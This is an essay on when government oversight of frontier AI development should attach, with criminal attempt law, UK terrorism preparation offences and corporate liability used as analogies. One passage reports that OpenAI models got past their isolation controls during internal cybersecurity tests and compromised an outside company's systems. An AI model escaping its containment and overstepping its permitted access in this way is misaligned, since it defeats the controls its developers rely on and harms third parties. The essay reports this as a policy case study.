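# When Oversight of a Frontier AI Project Should Begin, Before the Model Exists

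## How a frontier model is built and what it means for oversight to attach

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend months or years building each model. The developer raises money, finds electricity, buys or rents specialised chips, gathers data and runs experiments, and then starts the training run, one very large computation that produces the model. A government that wants to oversee such a project has to decide when oversight should start. A legal duty *attaches* when it begins to bind someone, and the *trigger* is whatever makes it attach. The trigger can be an act (signing a contract for chips), a quantity (a training run above a certain size) or a state of knowledge (the developer's conclusion that its next model could be dangerous).

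A duty that begins only when a dangerous model exists may come too late, because the model can do harm inside the company that built it and nobody can recall it once its files are public. A duty that begins with the first purchase of AI chips would cover a large part of the industry that has no frontier project. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, calls the general form of this problem in AI policy the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early risk adopting measures that do nothing or do harm, while those who wait for proof may leave people exposed. Criminal law faces a similar problem in deciding when preparing an offence becomes attempting it,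 although building an AI model is lawful.

### From the first money to release

A project usually starts with finance and hiring, though its stages overlap and a large company will have several projects at different stages at once. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the biggest developers commit far more to computing as a whole. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A company can still back out at this point, though it would break contracts and lose staff. The size of the budget also doesn't indicate which model it will fund, because the same money buys the computing that serves existing customers.

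Land and power have the longest lead times. Epoch AI estimates that a developer that wants new power stations must plan three to five years ahead. A developer that rents space in an existing data centre leaves this stage to the landlord. This stage produces a building with a large supply of electricity, which some other heavy user of computing can use if the AI project is cancelled.

The developer then needs chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units. A frontier training run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of them, networked into a cluster to work on one job. Buying chips is fairly easy to reverse, even though it looks like a commitment to build something. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX built data centres quickly and now rents part of the capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. A firm can also take chips it bought to serve customers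 and use them to train a new model, if the network between them is fast enough, and no new purchase will reveal the change.

Data collection is laborious and less conspicuous, and the resulting dataset is easy to delete or copy. Workers gather text, images and audio, largely from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. Some developers also remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge, so a decision at this stage can make the eventual model safer.

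Before committing to the main run, developers train many smaller models to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI reports that the trade calls these "derisking runs". One such run may be cheap, but research as a whole takes most of the money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and that only 9.6% of it went to the final training of released models. The shares for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. Three companies make a small sample, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending, because they keep chips less busy than a final run does. Even so, if a regulator first hears of a project when the main run starts, the company will usually have already spent heavily on the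 research behind it. The experiments also produce knowledge, which no one can take back. It leaves with employees and, as Denain and Wu point out, reaches competitors through publications and rumours.

The large pre-training run gives the model its general abilities. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and after each batch the software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. This takes weeks or months. Epoch AI finds that training times at the frontier have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that developers have economic reasons to stop at around nine months. The run produces a base model, which is stored as a set of files. The developer can interrupt the run, resume it from a saved copy, or delete everything. The step remains reversible as long as no copy has left the company, but the files can now be stolen.

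Post-training turns the base model into a usable one. Developers train it further on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They alternate this training with tests until they are satisfied with the results. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) treated this stage as small, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computing as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case the paper cited, excluding a small robotics model. The paper also cited estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Developers have since come to rely on post-training more. Epoch AI calculates that the final run for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of 2025, used less computing than its predecessor GPT-4.5's, although the whole development effort, including experiments,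 probably used more. A developer who dislikes the result of post-training can return to the base model and start again.

Employees then use the model inside the company before any customer can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate phases with their own safeguards. During internal deployment the developer can still delete the model but cannot undo what it has done. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests in 2026 and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training afterwards. A duty that began at release would not have applied to that incident.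 Outsiders also know particularly little about internal use.

A developer that keeps the weights and sells access over the internet can withdraw or change the model after release, but it loses that control if it publishes the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says open-weight models "cannot be recalled once released". Users can also remove the models' safeguards and run them where nobody is monitoring.

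Some of the irreversible steps in building a model come before the end. Experiments produce knowledge that nobody can withdraw, while buying chips, which is far more visible, commits the buyer to very little.

### Training compute

Many oversight proposals use the size of a training run, measured by its training compute, as their trigger. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Its usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law review article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled; the chip's performance is then the car's speed.

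Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give a one-line method for estimating the total from hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of training

The third factor is needed because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Large runs typically reach 30 to 50% of peak, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. The paper works through the example of ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020, whose developers reported about 2,500 chip-days on a chip with a peak of 125 trillion operations per second. At 30% of peak, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, is the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 FLOP, more than 12,000 times as much as ImageGPT.

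Developers can forecast the total computation for a training run before it begins. For most language models, it is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of word fragments in the training data, and developers choose both numbers. They must also reserve the chips and weeks of computing time in advance, so their budget already contains a usable estimate.

That means a rule can use the *planned* total as a trigger. The actual total builds up gradually, so if a rule counts only operations already performed and sets the line at 10^26 FLOP, a run of twice that size at a steady rate crosses the line halfway through. A rule that counts planned operations can attach before the first one, though it depends on the developer's honesty about the plan. Counting chips is a poor substitute for either, because it fixes only the first two factors in the formula and doesn't establish how long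 the cluster will run or what it will be used for.

There is also a dispute about what to include. Estimates commonly cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and post-training. Heim and Koessler defend this practice, arguing that fine-tuning adds little to the total and is impractical to measure because many firms repeat it on the same model. Their second argument is stronger than their first. By August 2026 OpenAI considered reinforcement learning runs risky enough to pause, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a hold on the largest one it had planned. A count that stops at the end of pre-training would leave out that run.

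### The ladder of oversight

"Oversight" covers duties of very different weight. From lightest to heaviest they form a ladder:

| Rung | What the developer must do | What the duty needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell an authority about a planned project or run | A plan |
| Registration | Join a standing register and keep the entry up to date | An organisation that will answer for the project |
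| Record-keeping | Keep logs of chips, experiments and tests, and hand them over on request | Activity to log |
| Inspection | Let officials or outside assessors examine sites, records and models | Something to examine |
| Permission | Wait for approval before taking a given step | Evidence about the risk of that step |
| Prohibition | Refrain from the step | Strong evidence, or a judgement that evidence would arrive too late |

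Oversight should begin at a different time for each rung, as the right-hand column shows. Notice can attach while the project is still a plan, because the developer already has the information and passing it on takes little effort. Record-keeping also has to start early, because nobody can reconstruct a year of experiments without logs. An inspector who arrives before there is a cluster or a model will find little of relevance to inspect.

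Deciding when to require permission is harder, because permission has to come before the step it controls, and that step often produces the evidence that would justify a refusal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the decision before pre-training. It starts with advance notice of large runs, then adds a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and perhaps ends with approval of the kind regulators already give to rocket launches. It notes that such runs already follow long planning and many internal checks, which suggests that the early requirements would add little work. A developer might reply that a notice requirement is more significant than it looks, because its own supporters expect it to grow into a permit requirement.

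OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, would place a check later, requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. By then testers have a base model to examine, whereas before pre-training they have only forecasts. The drawback of waiting is that by then the model can also be stolen. Under OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*, the trigger is what the company knows about a model's capability. A model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to deploy it.

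*Who Can Say No?* (2026) bases its argument on irreversibility instead. It proposes starting with a contract among laboratories and predicts that the most powerful systems will eventually need licensing, mandatory reporting and sanctions set by law. It also recommends that irreversible decisions, such as letting a system run when it acts faster than people can respond, require two-key approval and be made before the line, if at all. On this view, a project should need permission just before each irreversible step, at whatever stage it occurs.

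The trigger for a duty should therefore depend on the duty's purpose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for thresholds in general, and Heim and Koessler take the same approach to training compute. They would use compute as a first filter to decide which developers must notify the authorities and assess their models, but would generally base the choice of safeguards on tests of what the model can do.

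Any trigger can go wrong in two ways. *Overreach* means placing duties on projects that do not pose the kind of risk the rule addresses. *Evasion* means arranging a project that does pose that risk so that it does not meet the trigger.

How much each error matters depends on the rung. An overreaching notice rule makes a harmless developer do some paperwork, while an overreaching permit rule can leave thousands of chips idle for months. Evasion does a lot of damage even on the lowest rung, because an authority that never hears of a project cannot inspect it or refuse it permission.

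## How courts decide when preparation becomes an attempt

*§ 27.02 General Principles*, part of an American criminal law treatise, dates the general offence of attempt to 1784. Today a person commits an attempt by acting with intent to commit a crime and going far enough beyond preparation to deserve punishment. Judges disagree about how far is enough and have produced at least half a dozen tests. Anyone designing a trigger for AI oversight has a similar job, because they also have to pick one step out of a long series.

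### Reasons to wait and reasons to step in

Courts do not punish thoughts, and they are slow to punish plans because people who plan crimes sometimes drop them. Lawyers call the period in which someone can still turn back the *locus penitentiae*, or opportunity for repentance. Preparation also usually looks like ordinary activity, such as buying a ladder, so if police could arrest people at that stage, they would catch some who had no criminal plan.

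Waiting for the harm itself would defeat the purpose of having police. In *Stokes v. State*, a 1908 Mississippi case, a man set out with a gun to kill someone who happened not to come that way. The court considered this an attempt, asking whether a citizen must "imperil his existence up to the time of the actual menace" before the law would protect him. Weisberg, in *The Story of Rizzo*, a history of a leading New York case, worries that if officers can secure a conviction only by letting a suspect get very close to the crime, they may hold back and arrive too late.

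*Objectivist vs. Subjectivist Views of Criminality* (Robinson and Darley, 1998) compares the two views of what makes an attempt wrong that underlie these tests. Objectivists think the wrong is coming close to causing real harm, so they tend to measure how much the person still had to do. Subjectivists think it is showing a settled willingness to cause that harm, and they tend to measure how much the person had already done.

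### Tests that measure what remains to be done

The simplest rule is the *last act* test, under which a person commits an attempt only after doing everything they believe the crime requires. *§ 27.06. Actus Reus of Criminal Attempts*, from the same treatise, gives the examples of a would-be murderer, who has to pull the trigger, and an art thief, who has to start taking the painting off the wall. (*Actus reus* is the conduct part of a crime.) Lawyers associate the test with the English case *R v Eagleton* (1855), in which a baker supplied underweight loaves for the poor and handed in the vouchers for payment. The court upheld his conviction for attempting to obtain money by false pretences because he had nothing left to do but wait. The rule is clear, but police could hardly ever prevent a crime under it. No American jurisdiction now requires a last act in every case.

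Under the *physical proximity* test, the person must have finished preparing and begun to move directly towards the offence. In *People v. Sullivan*, a New York case of 1903, Judge Edgar Cullen gave the example of a man who buys a pistol to shoot someone. Buying the pistol is probably not attempted murder, and travelling to the victim's house may not be either. If the man then approaches the victim and someone seizes him before he can draw, he has attempted murder. The example is persuasive, but the test largely restates the problem, because a court must already know where preparation ends to apply it. Proximity can also mean closeness in either space or time. A person who has posted a bomb may have nothing more to do, yet be hundreds of miles from the victim.

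Under the *dangerous proximity* test, as Robinson and Darley describe it, a court weighs how near the act is to completion, and also the gravity of the intended offence and the probability that the conduct will bring it about. One source of the test is *Commonwealth v. Peaslee*, decided in Massachusetts in 1901. Peaslee had arranged combustible material in a building so that it needed only a lit candle, and had offered an employee money to light it. The employee refused. Later the two men drove towards the building, but Peaslee changed his mind about a quarter of a mile away. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then the state's chief justice, wrote that preparation can amount to an attempt when it comes very near to the act, even if the crime still needs "a further exertion of the will". He called it "a question of degree". The court nevertheless set the conviction aside, because the indictment mentioned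 the materials but not the request to the employee.

A generation later, both sides in *People v. Rizzo* quoted *Peaslee*. On 14 January 1927 Charles Rizzo and three other men, two of them armed, drove around the Bronx looking for Charles Rao, whom they expected to be carrying a payroll of about $1,200. They tried a bank and several building sites. Police followed them and arrested all four at the last site before they had found Rao, who turned up soon afterwards. The jury convicted the men of attempted robbery, and Rizzo received a sentence of seven and a half to fifteen years.

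New York's highest court praised the police but reversed the conviction. It held that an attempt must come so near to the crime that "in all reasonable probability" the crime would have happened without interference. The men had not come that near because they had not found their victim. The other three had not appealed, and they stayed in prison until the governor pardoned them in January 1928. Weisberg points out that the court never explained why nearness should be the rule. He also notes that if Rao had arrived a moment earlier, the men might have needed only to pull out their guns. Whether they received a long sentence or an acquittal therefore depended on when Rao arrived, which had no bearing on how dangerous the four men were.

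Rizzo's lawyers had also argued that nobody can attempt a robbery when there is no one there to rob. This resembles the *indispensable element* test, under which a person who still lacks something the crime requires has not attempted it. New York's courts had already rejected similar reasoning in *People v. Moran* (1890), which upheld a pickpocket's conviction although the prosecution had not shown that there was anything to steal. As the prosecutors argued in *Rizzo*, a lawyer who frames the facts narrowly enough can describe any interrupted crime as impossible. A careful criminal can also exploit the test by waiting until the end to get the last essential item.

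The *probable desistance* test is based on a prediction rather than distance. A person has committed an attempt if they would probably have carried on without outside interference. The trial judge in *Rizzo* similarly told the jury to convict if the men would have completed the robbery had the police not intercepted them, and the jury convicted. The appeal court also considered probability but required nearness as well, and so reached the opposite result on the same evidence. The test's weakness is that nobody can check the prediction after an arrest, and people can change their minds late. Peaslee turned round after he had prepared the fire and travelled most of the way to the building.

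### Tests that measure what the person has done

Under the *unequivocality* test, the conduct has to reveal the criminal purpose by itself, without the defendant's words. In *People v. Miller* (1935), a man who had threatened to kill another man carried a rifle into the field where his target was working and stopped as if to load it. He never took aim. The California Supreme Court reversed his conviction for attempted murder because nobody could be certain that he had come to shoot. He might have come to demand that a constable, who was also in the field, arrest the other man. The test protects innocent people well by making a court ignore the best evidence it has, in this case an explicit threat, when it decides whether the conduct went far enough.

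Most modern American codes use a *substantial step* test. It comes from the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, completed in 1962. The person must take a substantial step in a course of conduct that they plan to end in the crime, and the step must be "strongly corroborative of the actor's criminal purpose". The code lists seven kinds of conduct that can qualify:

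- lying in wait for the intended victim, or searching for or following them
- enticing the victim to the place where the crime is to happen
- reconnoitring that place
- unlawfully entering a building, vehicle or enclosure where the crime is to happen
- possessing materials for the crime that are specially designed for unlawful use, or that can serve no lawful purpose in the circumstances
- possessing, collecting or making materials for the crime at or near the place, where this serves no lawful purpose
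- soliciting an innocent person to carry out part of the crime

If the conduct is on the list and strongly corroborates the purpose, a judge cannot dismiss the case on the ground that the person had not done enough, but the jury can still acquit. Weisberg concludes that Rizzo would have fared badly under the code, because he was searching for his victim.

According to the commentary to Hawaii's version of the test, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Criminal Attempt*, courts should measure what the defendant has already done and disregard how much remained. This allows courts to find an attempt at an earlier stage, though possession alone is often not enough. In 2005, a Hawaii appeals court found too little evidence of a substantial step towards distributing methamphetamine in the case of a defendant who had the drug but, on the evidence, had not offered or agreed to distribute any.

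The test depends heavily on proof of intent, which police may obtain by improper means. In *Rizzo*, the crucial evidence came from statements the men gave at the police station after officers had struck two of them. Weisberg suggests that this risk was an unstated justification for the older, stricter tests, because a court has to rely more on confessions when it convicts on conduct far from the crime.

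The Colorado Supreme Court's *People v. Lehnert* (2007) shows how much the choice of test can matter. In July 2001 a gun shop owner refused to sell gunpowder to Charity Lehnert, who would not say why she wanted it, and reported her to the Denver police. Days later a friend of Lehnert's told police that she planned to kill two officers with pipe bombs, one of whom worked at a prison where she had been an inmate. Police searched her apartment and found two metal pipes, end caps with holes drilled in them, wire, a battery, shotgun shells full of gunpowder and directions to that officer's house. According to the friend, Lehnert had driven past the house many times. A detective testified that she had everything needed for a pipe bomb except a completed switch.

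The jury convicted Lehnert of attempted murder and the judge sentenced her to 30 years. The state's court of appeals reversed the conviction, largely because she had not finished the bombs or placed them near the victim. The Colorado Supreme Court held that the legislature had abandoned this kind of proximity reasoning. Colorado's statute goes slightly further than the Model Penal Code, because any conduct is enough if it strongly corroborates the *firmness* of the person's purpose. Lehnert had stated her purpose repeatedly, so the jury only had to decide whether her actions showed that she meant it. When one shop refused her gunpowder, she got it from another in shotgun shells. The court added that a complex scheme can itself be evidence of firm purpose, because it takes so much deliberate work.

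Lehnert might still have stopped, and the Model Penal Code allows for that with a defence of *renunciation*, or abandonment. A person who has already done enough to be guilty of an attempt can escape liability by giving up the effort or preventing the crime, provided the change of heart is voluntary and complete. It is not voluntary if the person stops because the risk of detection has risen or the crime has become harder to commit, and it is not complete if the person is only waiting for a better moment or switching to a similar victim. The older common law had no such defence. The code needed one because it made liability start early and graded most attempts as seriously as the completed crime. Without the defence, someone who had taken one substantial step would have had little legal reason to stop.

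### The English test and a proposed offence of preparation

The Criminal Attempts Act 1981, which applies in England and Wales, requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory" to the offence. In *R v Geddes* (1996), a jury convicted a man of attempted false imprisonment after he had trespassed in a school lavatory with a large knife, rope and masking tape. The prosecution argued that he was lying in wait for a boy. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because he had only got himself ready and had not yet tried to commit the offence.

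The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, thought the reasoning in *Geddes* far too narrow. Its *Conspiracy and Attempts* (2009) illustrates the problem with an invented case. A man creeps up behind his victim and takes his hands out of his pockets to strangle him, but a police officer seizes the man's hands just before he strikes. Under the *Geddes* reasoning, the man has not attempted murder.

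In 2007 the Commission had proposed replacing the offence with two. "Attempt" would have covered only the last acts. A new offence of "criminal preparation", with the same maximum penalty, would have covered earlier conduct that was already part of carrying out the plan. The courts would have had a list of examples to guide them. Mere preparation would have remained lawful, so someone who bought a knife to store and then kill with some days later would have committed neither offence.

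Police organisations supported the idea, while the Crown Prosecution Service, the Criminal Bar Association and the council representing circuit judges opposed it. The Commission answered eleven objections in its 2009 report. One was that the word "preparation" would lead courts to read the new offence too widely, much as the word "attempt" had led some of them to read the existing one too narrowly. The Commission accepted this concern as legitimate, but it dropped the idea because of a different objection, which was that courts had interpreted the existing offence broadly more often than narrowly and Parliament could fill any gap with a specific offence. Parliament had done so after *Geddes* by making it a crime to trespass with intent to commit a sexual offence.

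The Commission therefore withdrew the proposal. The Law Commission's *Impact Assessment of Conspiracy and Attempts Report* (2009) predicted that new offences would cause uncertainty and litigation, and recorded the criticism that courts might read them too widely or too narrowly. The report's more modest recommendations on attempt and conspiracy did not become law either, and the project page for the Law Commission's *Conspiracy and Attempts* lists them as "accepted but will not be implemented".

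The Commission also rejected a more ambitious scheme from the legal scholar J. Rogers. It would have made a person guilty of preparation if they had a settled intention to commit a crime and did anything that contributed to the crime and corroborated that intention. The Commission agreed with another scholar, C. M. V. Clarkson, that the need for a new offence is easier to judge when the offence covers specific acts in a specific context and targets a clearly defined harm. Parliament has followed that approach for preparing terrorism. For AI, the same reasoning favours a rule that names particular steps in building a model over a general duty on anyone preparing something dangerous. It also pushes legislators to specify exactly which harm they want to prevent.

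### The sliding scale

Whatever test they use, courts apply it more strictly in some cases than in others. *§ 27.06. Actus Reus of Criminal Attempts* describes two tendencies. The more serious the crime, the earlier a court is likely to find an attempt. The more clearly the prosecution proves intent, the less close to completion the conduct has to be. The court in *Stokes* stated the second tendency as a rule, holding that "slight acts" are enough once someone's design is clear. The Law Commission recognised the first when it dropped its 2007 proposal, observing that English judges can already draw the line earlier for more serious offences and suggesting that they might be doing so without realising it.

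Lehnert's case was at the far end of both scales, since she had announced a plan to commit murder. But Rizzo won his appeal even though his companions had confessed to planning an armed robbery with him. The scale therefore describes a tendency, and no court has worked out how much more serious a crime must be to make up for a given lack of proximity.

Graver threatened harm justifies earlier action because the consequences of acting too late are worse, while clearer proof of intent justifies it because the state is less likely to be acting against an innocent person. A suspected plan to commit mass murder threatens grave harm, but there might be almost no evidence for it. In a criminal trial the accused is still protected, because the prosecution must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt however terrible the crime, but a regulator who relied on gravity alone would not be restrained by any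 such requirement.

### What ordinary people think

In *Justice, Liability, and Blame* (1995), Robinson and Darley tested these rules on members of the public. Each participant read eleven versions of a story about a locksmith who decides to steal valuable coins from a shop's safe. The versions differed in how far he got, and the researchers matched several to the legal tests. For each version, participants chose no criminal liability, liability without punishment, or a sentence on a scale from 1 (one day in prison) to 11 (death).

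| How far the locksmith gets | Test this satisfies | No liability | No punishment (with or without liability) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides to steal the coins and does nothing | None | 65% | 77% | 1.46 |
| Returns to check that the safe is still there | Substantial step | 50% | 73% | 1.54 |
| Makes a special tool for opening the safe | Unequivocality | 42% | 65% | 1.81 |
| Drives to the shop, but police stop him on the way | Probable desistance | 27% | 62% | 1.88 |
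| Is opening the safe when police catch him | Dangerous proximity | 0% | 0% | 5.35 |
| Takes the coins home | Completed crime | 0% | 0% | 6.12 |

The punishment participants favored rose sharply when the locksmith began to open the safe. Robinson and Darley translate the average score at that point into 1.8 years in prison, compared with about a week when he only checked on the safe. Opinions about liability changed more gradually. When police stopped him on the way to the shop, 73% of participants wanted to hold him liable, but only 38% wanted to punish him. In their 1998 article, Robinson and Darley concluded that the public agrees with modern codes about where liability should begin but prefers the older law's lighter penalties for attempts.

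Participants also treated abandonment as a strong reason not to punish. If the locksmith was about to open the safe and gave up out of pity for the owner, 85% would not have punished him. If he stopped because he saw a police officer, 65% would not have punished him. The Model Penal Code would give him a defence only in the first situation.

Robinson and Darley acknowledge that they did not use large random samples, and the percentages in this experiment are all consistent with a group of only 26 people. Participants knew for certain what the locksmith intended, which a jury never does. The experiment also covered only one property crime, so it can't show whether people would accept earlier intervention for more serious harm. The results do suggest that many people distinguish between legal scrutiny of someone's preparations and punishment for them, and a duty to notify depends on that distinction.

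### What carries over to AI

Nobody could prosecute a developer for attempting to build a frontier model, because building one is lawful. Attempt law would rarely apply even if the model later killed people, because a person must generally intend a crime to be guilty of attempting it, and recklessness is not enough. The Hawaii commentary, for example, quotes an explanation that reckless driving is not attempted manslaughter. Most concern about frontier AI involves accidents or misuse by others, so a developer's fault, if any, will usually be recklessness or carelessness. For an oversight trigger, the relevant intent is to train a very capable model, which companies often announce themselves.

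The substantial step test relies mainly on criminal purpose, so a trigger for AI oversight would lack the test's main safeguard. The duties that follow are much lighter, though. Rizzo faced years in prison, whereas a developer who notifies an authority loses some staff time and perhaps some secrecy. The argument from repentance is also weak against a notice requirement, since a company can file a notice and then drop the project. It is stronger against heavier duties such as a permission requirement, because a refusal places a large burden on people who have done nothing wrong.

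Notice requirements need penalties, and penalties bring punishment back, but the developer would be punished for failing to file, which is a completed breach with a definite date. That makes clarity more important than it is in attempt law. When Holmes called attempt a question of degree, he left the answer to a court that would look back at the facts, whereas a developer has to apply the trigger to its own project in advance. It can do that with a planned quantity of computing or a named act, but it would struggle with a phrase like "more than merely preparatory".

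The proximity tests also transfer poorly because nobody can measure how far away harm from an AI model is. Rizzo's plan had an intended victim and day, so a court could say how far away the robbery was. Harm from a model may come from a later version or from a user the developer has never met, or it may never come. Legislators can instead measure the distance to a technical event, such as the start of the main training run or the first use of the model inside the company, but they have to choose that event and justify the choice.

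Corroboration is more useful. A company with many AI chips may only be serving customers, much as the defendant in Hawaii may not have been about to distribute anything. The Model Penal Code's phrase "no lawful purpose" doesn't help, because chips, data, electricity and the model itself all have lawful uses. But the Colorado court's observation about complex schemes does apply. When a company reserves a large cluster for months, assembles a training dataset and runs a series of experiments on smaller models, each act makes the innocent explanation of the others less likely. A regulator could treat such a combination as evidence of a frontier project without implying that the project is wrong.

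Irreversibility also matters for AI oversight, but in a different way. Judges treat a person's ability to turn back as a reason to delay liability, whereas regulators must make any demand for permission before an AI company loses that ability. Thieves can take it away by stealing the model's weights, so regulators cannot rely on the company's good intentions as a court might rely on a would-be criminal's second thoughts.

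The gravity of a possible harm is a good reason to begin oversight earlier, but only when considered with some estimate of its probability, as in the dangerous proximity test. Otherwise a sufficiently frightening scenario would justify regulating the first purchase of a chip. Criminal law also limits how much gravity can justify by requiring proof of intent, whereas AI regulation has to set that limit by adjusting how burdensome the duty is, so that weak evidence of a very grave harm supports little more than a notice requirement.

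A regulatory scheme should also allow for abandonment, in a simpler form. A developer that cancels its project should be able to end most of its duties, or it will have less reason to cancel. Its motive should not matter. A would-be robber who stops for fear of detection cannot use the defence, but a regulator should be content if a company gives up a dangerous training run because it fears an inspection. It matters more that the abandonment is complete. A company that stops a run but keeps the partly trained weights can resume it later, so its duties should continue. If it sells the weights, it has passed the project to the buyer, who should take on the duties.

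## How intent is proved when the act looks innocent

For terrorism, the British Parliament has gone further than any of the attempt tests. Section 5 of the *Terrorism Act 2006*, drafted after the London bombings of July 2005, applies to anyone who intends to commit acts of terrorism or help someone else commit them, and who "engages in any conduct in preparation for giving effect to his intention". The person need not have chosen a target or even a type of attack. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

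The official notes to the *Terrorism Act 2006* explain that section 5 fills a gap left by the offences of attempt and conspiracy. Attempt requires an act that is more than merely preparatory, conspiracy requires an agreement, and both require a plan for a specific crime. Someone collecting equipment alone, for an attack they had not yet settled on, had committed neither offence. Under section 5, a person who intends terrorism commits an offence by possessing things that could be used for it, even if not immediately.

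The substantial step test requires an act that corroborates the purpose, but section 5 does not. If two people buy the same rucksack and only one means to carry a bomb in it, the purchases look identical, so the case against that buyer depends almost entirely on proving intent. Prosecutors often have to prove it indirectly, because police who step in early find few physical traces of a plan.

### Mindset material

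Dinesson (2024), in *A terrorist mindset*, studied the evidence that British prosecutors use to prove intent. Lawyers call it "mindset material", and it can include almost anything that suggests sympathy with terrorists. Dinesson read appeal judgments, the Crown Prosecution Service's summaries of cases it had won between 2016 and 2020, reports by the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, parliamentary debates and news reports, and interviewed two prosecutors and four defence lawyers with long experience of terrorism cases.

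Prosecutors in these cases relied on internet searches, diaries, poems, memes, past relationships and posts on extremist forums. In one case the material included animated images that a messaging app may have saved to the accused's laptop automatically.

Prosecutors use mindset material to decide whether to treat a case as terrorism. At trial they use it to prove intent and cast doubt on innocent explanations, and judges later use it to assess how dangerous the person is. According to Dinesson, the prosecution in *R v Tabbakh* (2009) proved intent from violent videos and propaganda that the accused possessed and had not explained. Possessing propaganda is not a crime in itself, and Dinesson questions whether a failure to explain it should help convict anyone.

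Prosecutors also use such material when the offence does not require proof of intent. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. The Independent Reviewer wrote in 2023 that juries "may baulk" at convicting under section 58 unless they believe the accused is a terrorist or sides with terrorists. Even when Parliament leaves intent out of a broad offence, prosecutors and jurors may still consider it, with no statutory definition to guide them.

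Dinesson concludes that mindset material is a poor basis for inferring a terrorist mindset. Someone planning an attack can watch the same videos and make the same searches as someone who is lonely, curious or fantasising. An obsessive interest in military matters may result from autism, and neurodiversity is increasingly common among the young people in these cases. One defence lawyer suggested that a merely curious person would look at both sides of an issue, but Dinesson thinks this is too simple because algorithms show people more of what they have already watched. Judges warn juries about the material's limits, but the defence lawyers doubted that the warnings had much effect.

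The study cannot show how often the inference is wrong. The Crown Prosecution Service's summaries cover only successful prosecutions, there were only six interviews, and nobody can know what the defendants would have done if the police had left them alone. It is more convincing on why prosecutors rely on this evidence. The offences are so broad that officials have to choose whom to prosecute, and they do so partly by the kind of person the suspect seems to be. Dinesson therefore wants Parliament to narrow the offences and thinks better guidance for prosecutors and juries would not be enough.

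Critics object that offences of this kind punish character. One defence lawyer told Dinesson that they risked criminalising people "because of their views". If almost any act can satisfy the offence, a conviction may depend on the defendant's attitude and a prediction about where it would have led. Lee, in *Criminalising Pre-Inchoate Terrorism-Related Offences*, asks whether a state can justify such early liability as punishment for a culpable wrong, or whether it lies outside the proper limits of criminal law.

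Defenders of the offence answer that police can save lives only if they can act before an attack. *Preparation of Terrorist Acts, Section 5 Terrorism Act 2006* (Lowe, 2021), an article by a retired police officer, describes two cases. Safiyya Shaikh filmed the security arrangements at St Paul's Cathedral and told undercover officers, who she thought were friends, that she planned to bomb it and a nearby hotel. Jack Renshaw, a neo-Nazi, bought a machete to kill the MP Rosie Cooper and boasted about the plan to other extremists. Both pleaded guilty and received life sentences. A court that followed *Geddes* would probably have found that neither had yet attempted murder.

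These cases support the offence where the accused has announced a plan and taken a practical step towards it, but not where the only evidence is videos and search histories. Even Shaikh told the police that she'd had doubts and hadn't known how to stop.

An AI developer's plans should be easier to prove than the intentions of terrorists, who hide them. A company that wants to spend billions of dollars on a model has to write the plan down, get it approved internally and persuade investors to pay for it. The regulator would only have to prove that the plan existed.

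But a regulator could still make the mistake of judging a company by its attitudes. A start-up that boasts of building superintelligence with a few dozen chips resembles Krenar Lusha, a defendant in one of Dinesson's cases, who told women online that he was a terrorist and a sniper. The prosecution used these boasts against him, but he also had a large quantity of petrol and some manuals about explosives. A regulator should look for similar evidence that a company has the means to carry out its plans, such as a large stock of chips.

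### Whose intention counts as the company's

A company has no mind of its own, so the law has to decide whose intentions and knowledge count as the company's. Under US federal law since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a company has generally been liable for crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. A research manager's secret plan for a frontier training run could therefore count as the company's plan.

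English law has traditionally treated only the faults of the people at the top of a company as the company's own. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1972), the House of Lords held that the manager of one shop was too junior for his failings to count as Tesco's, so the company could blame him for a misleading price. This approach favours large companies, which have more layers between the directors and the work. In 2023 Parliament widened the rule for economic crimes so that companies are also liable for offences by their senior managers.

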